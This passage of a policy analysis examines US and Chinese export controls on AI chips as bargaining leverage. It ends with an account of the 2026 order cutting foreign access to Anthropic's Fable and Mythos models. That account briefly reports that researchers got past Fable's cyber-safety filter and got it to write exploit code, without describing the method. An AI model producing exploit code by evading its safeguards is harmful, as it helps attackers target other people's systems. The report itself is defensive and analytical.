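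The delay gives the target time to negotiate, find other suppliers or smuggle chips. Better algorithms also help it do more with its old chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A state with a fixed number of chips can therefore still train better models each year, although its rivals benefit from the same progress and also get new chips.

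A state's stock of chips and downloaded models also loses value. Chips break down. A downloaded model will perform as well in three years as it does today, but by then the state's competitors will be using something better. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare this to air power. A country can buy foreign fighter jets, but if it cannot design and build its own, it will always rely on a foreign partner in the supply chain, including for each new generation of jets. A country that borrows another's aircraft carrier is worse off because it can lose access at any moment, and a state that rents chips abroad is in much the same position.

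### Oil, satellites and encryption

An embargo on chips is harder to get around than one on oil, but it takes longer to hurt. Oil has many sellers, and Farrell and Newman point out that the international market is diversified enough to have no single point of control. A country that one producer refuses to supply can usually buy from another. Large buyers have similar trouble putting pressure on a seller. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas have been less effective, according to Clayton and colleagues, because China and India kept buying. A chip embargo takes longer to hurt because a GPU keeps working for years, whereas a power station burns its fuel and needs more the next day.

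Online access to a closed model has few suppliers, as chips do, and users consume it as it arrives, as they do oil. Both features favour the state that controls the supply. If users had no open-weight models to fall back on, control of this access would probably be the strongest source of leverage.

Satellite navigation shows that a state can lose leverage without using it. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial will lead even allies to build duplicates, because they never fully believe assurances that they will keep access.

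The same motive probably exists for AI, but the means are much harder to obtain. A navigation system can be finished and then maintained. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a European or Indian AI equivalent of Galileo would have to be paid for repeatedly, at a rising price.

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Coordination is still necessary because no single country makes all the parts of an advanced chip. But CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, which Western governments could stop at a border, while some of today's controls apply to services that a company provides continuously. CoCom was also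 designed to hold the Soviet Union back rather than to win concessions from it, so it is a better example of denial than of bargaining.

The encryption controls of the 1990s are the best precedent for open weights. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the software, industry lobbied against the rules, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled them. Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but a large model needs scarce chips and falls behind within months, whereas encryption software ran on ordinary computers and a good method stayed useful for years.

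Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls that eventually fail still "fail slowly". A country that loses access to the best models for a year or two, while they are improving quickly, suffers real harm before the controls collapse.

### Do states really hold the resource?

Companies own the chips and the models and want to sell them, which raises the question of whether the United States has leverage or only Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI do. Farrell and Newman argue that businesses nearly always build hubs for profit, and that states with authority over those businesses later use the hubs for other purposes. Companies can make this politically difficult. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment found American chipmakers sceptical of wider hardware controls and Meta strongly opposed to controls on weights. Companies can lobby against an order, but they generally have to obey it once it is in force.

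Private ownership can even give a coercing state more choices. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that dominant states pressure foreign firms as well as foreign governments, and can often pursue the same goal through either. For example, US officials who want to keep lithography machines out of China could press the manufacturer or the Dutch government.

The objection is stronger for promises. A government can forbid a company to serve a country much more easily than it can make the company serve that country well and at a fair price for ten years. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the companies also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. A dependent state that makes concessions to Washington still cannot be sure what the company will do, which lowers q in the model.

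### Does coercion drive customers away?

Farrell and Newman expect that the more often a state exploits its hubs, the harder others will work to avoid them. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports a similar argument that American export controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow.

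In a model that Maggiori presented at the Bank for International Settlements, each country that moves to its own alternative makes the dominant system less attractive to those that remain, which can lead more of them to leave. The model fits payment systems better than chips. SWIFT becomes less useful to a bank when other banks leave, but a French laboratory's GPUs work just as well after Indonesia stops buying GPUs, and the laboratory may even find it easier to get more. However, chipmakers need large sales to fund each new generation, so enough departures would eventually affect the remaining buyers too.

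For chips, the better reply is that it takes a very long time to stop relying on US suppliers. China has had more reason to do so than any other country, and more money to spend on it. Yet eight years after the ZTE affair, Huawei's output of AI compute is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Until China has chips to spare, other countries that want to switch have hardly any other supplier.

A state can replace a closed model much faster than it can replace its supply of chips. A ministry that already has suitable chips can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, and then needs perhaps weeks or months to test it and adapt its software. Threats to withdraw models should therefore weaken sooner than threats to withhold chips.

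## How has control of chips and data centres been used as leverage?

The United States has used its control of AI chips both to hold China back and to win concessions from other countries. The simplest test of whether a restriction is denial or bargaining is whether the target could have done something to get access. China had no such option in October 2022.

### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, to export advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them to China. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". He did not name anything China could do to have the controls lifted, so they served to deny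 China the technology rather than to win concessions from it.

The first version of the US export controls covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. The threshold for power was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just below that of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia slowed the data links on its chips and kept selling them in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for data links. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but very fast memory, so it was poor for training but good for inference. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making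 tools.

The 2023 revision also required licences for more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because BIS wanted to prevent buyers there from passing chips on to China. This also gave Washington something to bargain with, since Gulf companies now needed its permission to buy the best American chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last big chip measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, tried to use licensing to offer chips to most of the world on standing terms. Published on 15 January 2025, it required a licence for advanced chips going to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

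The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could import chips freely, but for certain transactions they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on outside the group or rent out remote access to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, which would get almost no chips. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

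A middle-tier country could get chips by three main routes, each with a limit in TPP. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the limits convert to H100s as follows.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| National allocation | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved data-centre company from outside the top tier | About 5 billion by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |

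American and allied cloud companies could apply for a broader approval, which the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) calls universal. Companies with this approval could keep no more than a quarter of their AI compute outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. These limits would have kept most of the world's AI compute in the United States and allied countries, however fast demand grew elsewhere.

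The rule denied chips to China and offered them to more than a hundred other countries on stated conditions. According to the White House's fact sheet, a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double its national allocation to about 100,000 chips.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would not restrict access to it. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, so each stronger open-weight release would have freed some closed models from control.

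On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster, industry and partner governments protested against the rule, and companies then spent eighteen months unsure which parts of it still applied. BIS formally removed the rule, including its category for model weights, in November 2026. Since the scheme never operated, nobody knows how many governments would have accepted its terms.

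### The Gulf deals

The day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump was in Riyadh, starting a tour in which separate deals replaced the rule's common terms for access to chips. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had money, land and cheap energy for data centres, but they lacked chips, and Huawei did not have enough to offer them a serious alternative.

The public record of these deals consists of fact sheets, company statements and licence announcements. The largest numbers come from press reports or company plans.

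| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed by the Commerce Department in November 2025 | Chips equal to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | The same number for Humain, a state-owned AI company |
| Planned or reported | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi; reportedly 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, according to the companies |
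| Commitments to Washington | Build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE; tighten rules against diversion | Security and reporting requirements for Humain; an investment pledge of $600 billion, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
| Chinese technology | G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware | Humain's chief executive promised not to buy from Huawei |

The licences for G42 and Humain covered far fewer chips than the headline figures. G42's 35,000 chips are 7 percent of what the UAE would reportedly receive in a year. But if each GB300 counts as one processor, G42's chips have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for the country over three years. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s (about 19,000 H100s) to its own data centres in the UAE.

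American companies would reportedly operate most of the chips in the UAE. If so, the US government could still cut off service after the chips arrived, because it would keep its power over the operators even though the UAE controlled the territory.

The promises about Chinese technology came from only one company, G42. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it could not work with both the American and Chinese sides, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later. But Emirati telephone operators had built their 5G networks with Huawei equipment, and Huawei had opened a cloud region in Riyadh.

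Still, offering chips seems to have worked where offering fighter jets had not. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35s, partly because Washington wanted Huawei removed from the UAE's telephone network, according to press reports. The later bargain over chips probably succeeded in part because replacing one AI company's servers was much cheaper than rebuilding a country's phone system.

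The investment pledges are harder to attribute to US control of chips. Saudi Arabia made its pledge alongside deals on arms and energy, and the two governments did not publish how much of the pledge was in exchange for each item. A Gulf fund might have invested in American data centres anyway because it expected them to make money.

### China's answer

China's strongest reply came through rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and several of the metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives.

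China had used smaller export restrictions as leverage before. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in some types of chip. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licences came slowly, and within weeks Ford had to stop production at a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets.

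The United States retaliated in May by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. By July the two sides had reached a truce, and the United States had lifted the software restrictions. It also said that month that it would allow sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this decision to the agreement on magnets. The United States had first restricted the H20 to keep it from China, but then used the restriction in a negotiation whose terms China helped to set.

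A second, larger round began in September 2025, when BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced controls that copied the American foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and China would review applications for use in advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October controls for a year, while the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut a tariff.

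China used rare earths to win a tariff cut, a delay to a rule that would have hit thousands of its companies, and probably access to the H20. But American officials refused to allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, even when car factories were closing, and the controls of October 2022 stayed in place.

China's threat was powerful because a cut in magnet supply does damage quickly. Car makers hold only a few weeks' stock, so their production lines would soon stop. A Chinese AI company that can't buy new chips can still use its old ones, so chip controls only make it fall further behind. That gives China an advantage in a dispute that lasts a few months.

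China has also used ordinary chips as leverage. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, simple chips for cars, because it feared that the owner was moving technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its products. European car makers had no quick replacement for the chips and warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

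China's rare-earth leverage weakens with use, just as chip leverage does. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheap Chinese supplies couldn't drive it out of business. But new refineries take years to build, so China's leverage will last for a while.

### Selling chips to China again

In December 2025 Trump went beyond allowing sales of the H20 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same computing speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details in January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The TPP limit is just above AMD's MI325X,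 at about 20,900, and well below Blackwell chips, at about 36,000.

An exporter had to show that its sales to China would not make American customers wait longer or use factory capacity needed for American orders. For each type of chip, it could ship China at most half the number it had shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese customer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and an American laboratory had to test a sample of every shipment.

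The new policy applied only to exports from the United States, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to enter the country on their way to China. The purpose was to let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff when they entered, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Supporters of selling H200s to China argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would remain dependent on them, and that Nvidia would earn money that might otherwise go to Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". Opponents argued that China is short of computing power and that every H200 sold there would reduce the shortage.

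At first neither side's prediction could be tested, because hardly any chips reached China. BIS granted licences in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). More Chinese companies had licensed access by then, but Li attributed continuing scrutiny to Beijing as well as Washington (2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

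The Chinese government had already discouraged the country's companies from buying the H20. Offering chips gives the United States less leverage if the Chinese government wants to avoid depending on them.

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, but the company said it had ended shipments and expected no Chinese data-centre revenue in the next quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000 chips, a little over a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licences as the result of an agreement between Washington and Beijing, whose future is now in doubt.

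These sales are hard to classify. They loosened a policy of denial, and the US government took a share of the revenue, but the January rule required nothing of the Chinese government itself. If the H200 sales were part of a larger bargain, neither government has said publicly what China gave in return.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It requires a licence for moving the chips, not for renting them out. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply such companies, or firms they own, with more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides applications case by case.

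That threshold, roughly 760 H100s, equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which fit in fewer than five standard racks. Running at full speed, 760 H100s would take about 21 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, but they could serve a finished model to many users.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia, and the sites are not linked, each is below the limit. If the operator runs them as one system, its total is 1,000, which is over the limit. A company could still rent small amounts from many unconnected operators, which would work quite well for inference but badly for training.

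The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, that change of use alone can require a licence. Chips inside foreign-made servers are covered too, however small their share of the server's value. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The penalty would restrict their supply of new chips as a way to control how they use the chips they already have.

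Lawyers may dispute how far the rule reaches. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of past deployments as significant but contestable. The rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old view that selling computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

One large exception is that a data centre needs no licence to run commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same chips can run these systems and train a language model on the same day, so the exception depends on operators knowing what their customers run.

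The second part of the rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs US permission to expand, while Microsoft can build in Malaysia without it. The third part makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to have advanced processors made at foreign factories without US scrutiny.

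This is a policy of denial towards China, but it is closer to coercive bargaining with the five countries and others where Chinese companies rent chips. Those countries can keep their access to chips by policing their data centres for Washington. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system.

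The rule's origin also suggests that export controls had become part of wider diplomacy. A press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury had also led the 2025 trade talks with China.

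### The defence bill

Congress may soon reduce the president's freedom to bargain with chips. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, and the House could vote on it within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains three sets of chip provisions.

The first measure, based on the AI Overwatch Act, would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The second, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track chips after export, by location or through inventory checks. A House committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes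 to none.

The third is the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. It would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. If they did not, American controls would apply to their companies. The main targets are ASML in the Netherlands, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Negotiators softened the act by replacing a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

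The politics had changed quickly. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. In November 2026 Huang resigned as chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed. US officials believe the Singapore firm may have supplied Nvidia chips to China, according to Stan. At a Senate hearing in early December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China.

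Democrats also criticised the use of chips in trade talks. Senate leader Charles Schumer accused Trump in September of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should settle the policy through legislation. The White House replied that its controls were the strictest in modern history.

If the bill becomes law, a president will find it harder to reverse a decision to deny chips, which will make Washington's threats more credible and its offers less so. For 18 months no American negotiator could promise China a Blackwell chip, and any promise of less advanced chips would have to get through a month of review in Congress, limits that supporters of denial would regard as the purpose of the law.

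Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to add them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. American technology companies, except Anthropic, lobbied against the measures too. A group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI argued in a letter to congressional leaders that tracking would make foreign customers trust American products less.

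### Did the controls work?

Supporters can point to the wide gap in computing power between the two countries, and to how little Huawei produces compared with Nvidia. Chinese developers have felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. People have also smuggled hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips into China, which they would not do if China had good substitutes of its own.

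But the controls did not create the whole gap. American technology companies can spend far more than their Chinese rivals and would probably have bought more chips anyway. Nobody knows how much of the American lead comes from the controls, because nobody can observe what China would have bought without them.

Critics say that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2022, a Chinese company had little reason to choose Huawei over Nvidia. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huawei's new customers now help pay for its research and put up with the faults in its software until engineers fix them.

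The disagreement over selling H200s to China depends largely on whether sales or manufacturing limits Huawei's output. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked buyers, each H200 sold in China would take a sale from it and slow its progress. If it already sells everything it can make, each H200 adds to China's total computing power. For now the evidence points to manufacturing. Huawei can't use TSMC, its Chinese suppliers can't buy the best lithography machines, and it still needs foreign memory. That supports the case against selling H200s in the next few years, and it suggests that export controls on chipmaking machines matter more than those on chips.

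The critics' argument is stronger over ten years. Guaranteed demand gives Chinese toolmakers and memory companies a reason to invest, and some of them will eventually succeed. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the controls, and even unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would probably not have persuaded Beijing to give up on making its own. The controls sped up this existing policy and, for several years, left China with much less computing power than it wanted.

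US chip controls have strained partnerships, but few partners have left so far. Governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, the Netherlands objects to the MATCH Act, and companies in Malaysia and Brazil now need licences that their American competitors do not. Yet Nvidia remains by far the most common supplier of government-backed AI projects, and the Gulf states waited years for its chips. Partners that resent Washington's terms have mostly had to accept them, and their resentment will matter more once China has chips to export.

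## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access to a running model?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreigners from using its two newest AI models. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had been out for three days. They are one system with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's filters on Fable, the public version, block most requests that might help someone break into a computer. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations search their own software for weaknesses.

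### From the order to its withdrawal

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", which included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it could comply only by shutting out everyone. Its older models kept running, including Opus 4.8, the next strongest.

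On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

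For a few days, some American companies could use the version with fewer safeguards, while allied governments could use neither version. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked that access days later.

### Two accounts of the reason

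The letter did not explain the security concern. The fullest version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The White House called the order "a last resort", according to the think tank CEPA.

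Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past a filter, but described the result as routine defensive work. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, foreign attackers could have got elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

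Banning users by nationality is also a strange way to deal with a faulty filter, because a model with a faulty filter is just as dangerous when Americans use it. The ban would make more sense if officials feared that a particular foreign government was using the models. Tech Policy Press mentions reporting that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account relies on a single source.

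The government and Anthropic were also already in a dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

### Is an answer an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. BIS had used them before to block chip sales to China. Just Security, a legal journal, found the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

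Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as Russia and China. That rule is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

The harder question is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Earlier American controls applied to shipped chips, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have applied to transferred weights. A person who types a question into Fable receives neither, because the weights never leave the company's servers. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's old advice that remote use is not an export covered software as well as computing power, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export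 law, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

Rozenshtein separates three things such an order could control. The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also be covered, since export law can apply to information needed to build a controlled item, such as a cyberattack tool. Access to the running model is the broadest target and has the weakest legal support.

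Commerce chose the broadest. The letter named the models themselves, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply as a "release" of the model that wrote it. The essay predicts that the government will point to distillation, in which a developer copies some of a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers. But in a similar case, the regulations already let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without an export licence for its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code from the program.

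An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later. BIS's November rule on remote access to chips returned to a firmer legal basis by requiring licences for moving the hardware.

### Allies object

Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, were about to meet in France. President Emmanuel Macron said there that it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself, warned that American companies would lose value if it switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (2026), report that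 he also warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Macron also led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Commission objected mainly to the lack of an exception for friendly countries. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

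Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. That would protect it from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but Washington could restrict access to OpenAI's models too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

### Was this leverage?

Allied governments could not have done anything to keep their access. Washington demanded no concession from them in June and received none before it lifted the order. The order was therefore a case of denial, and the allies were mostly bystanders to a dispute between the American government and an American company.

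Commerce did have leverage over Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing and research. Some of these promises extended existing work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

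The order gave other countries more reason to believe American threats and less reason to trust American promises. In the bargaining model above, it raised p, the probability that refusing leads to denial, by showing that Washington could cut off a model within a day. It also lowered q, the probability that conceding preserves access, because countries lost access without having refused anything. The EU was even preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains, when the order came.

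These changes can cancel out. Suppose an ally put p at 0.5 and q at 0.95 before June, and at 0.8 and 0.65 afterwards. The most it would concede to avoid the loss, as a share of that loss, is p + q − 1. This is 0.45 in both cases, so Washington has frightened the ally without gaining any bargaining power over it.

The quick reversal also weakened the threat, because a country that expects the next cut-off to last three weeks has little reason to concede much. Rozenshtein observed in the first days that the government wanted a fast settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

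It would have more reason to worry if cut-offs became routine, and withdrawing the order did not settle whether they will. In July an article in Tech Policy Press described the American system as "a de-facto licensing regime" for models. NCUSCR, an American committee on relations with China, reported that Congress and the administration were still considering limits on foreign access. The administration also wants foreign governments to build on American AI, but officials selling long-term contracts now have to explain what would prevent a similar order. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undercut this programme.

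### How much work did users lose?

Surprisingly, the best measurement of the effect on users found no dramatic change. On GitHub, where programmers share code, developers propose a change as a "pull request", and merging it adds the change to the project. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

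During the suspension, Fable's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82 percent to less than 1 percent, and three-quarters of the pull requests named Opus 4.8 instead. The developers' output barely changed. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

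This measure would probably miss a decline in quality. More than 90 percent of the developers' pull requests were merging within a week even before Fable, and in a sample that Hua checked, the developers had merged 95 percent themselves. The model was also only three days old, so nobody had had time to build much around it. Above all, developers had an excellent fallback in a slightly weaker model from the same company, in the same tool. An order against every American model would have been a much harsher test.

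After Fable returned, it accounted for only 27 percent of the group's pull requests. Some developers may have stopped trusting it, but Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use it and then started charging extra.

### Did customers move to open models?

Many observers expected companies and governments to turn to non-American models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who predicted that they would explore such models, including Chinese open ones. Shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30 percent on the Monday after the order, but the company was also releasing a strong new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at about the same time.

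The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each AI company's share of traffic and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers. Adding up the shares of the other Chinese companies in the same data suggests a different conclusion.

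| Week in June | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | Under 2% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | Under 2% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% |

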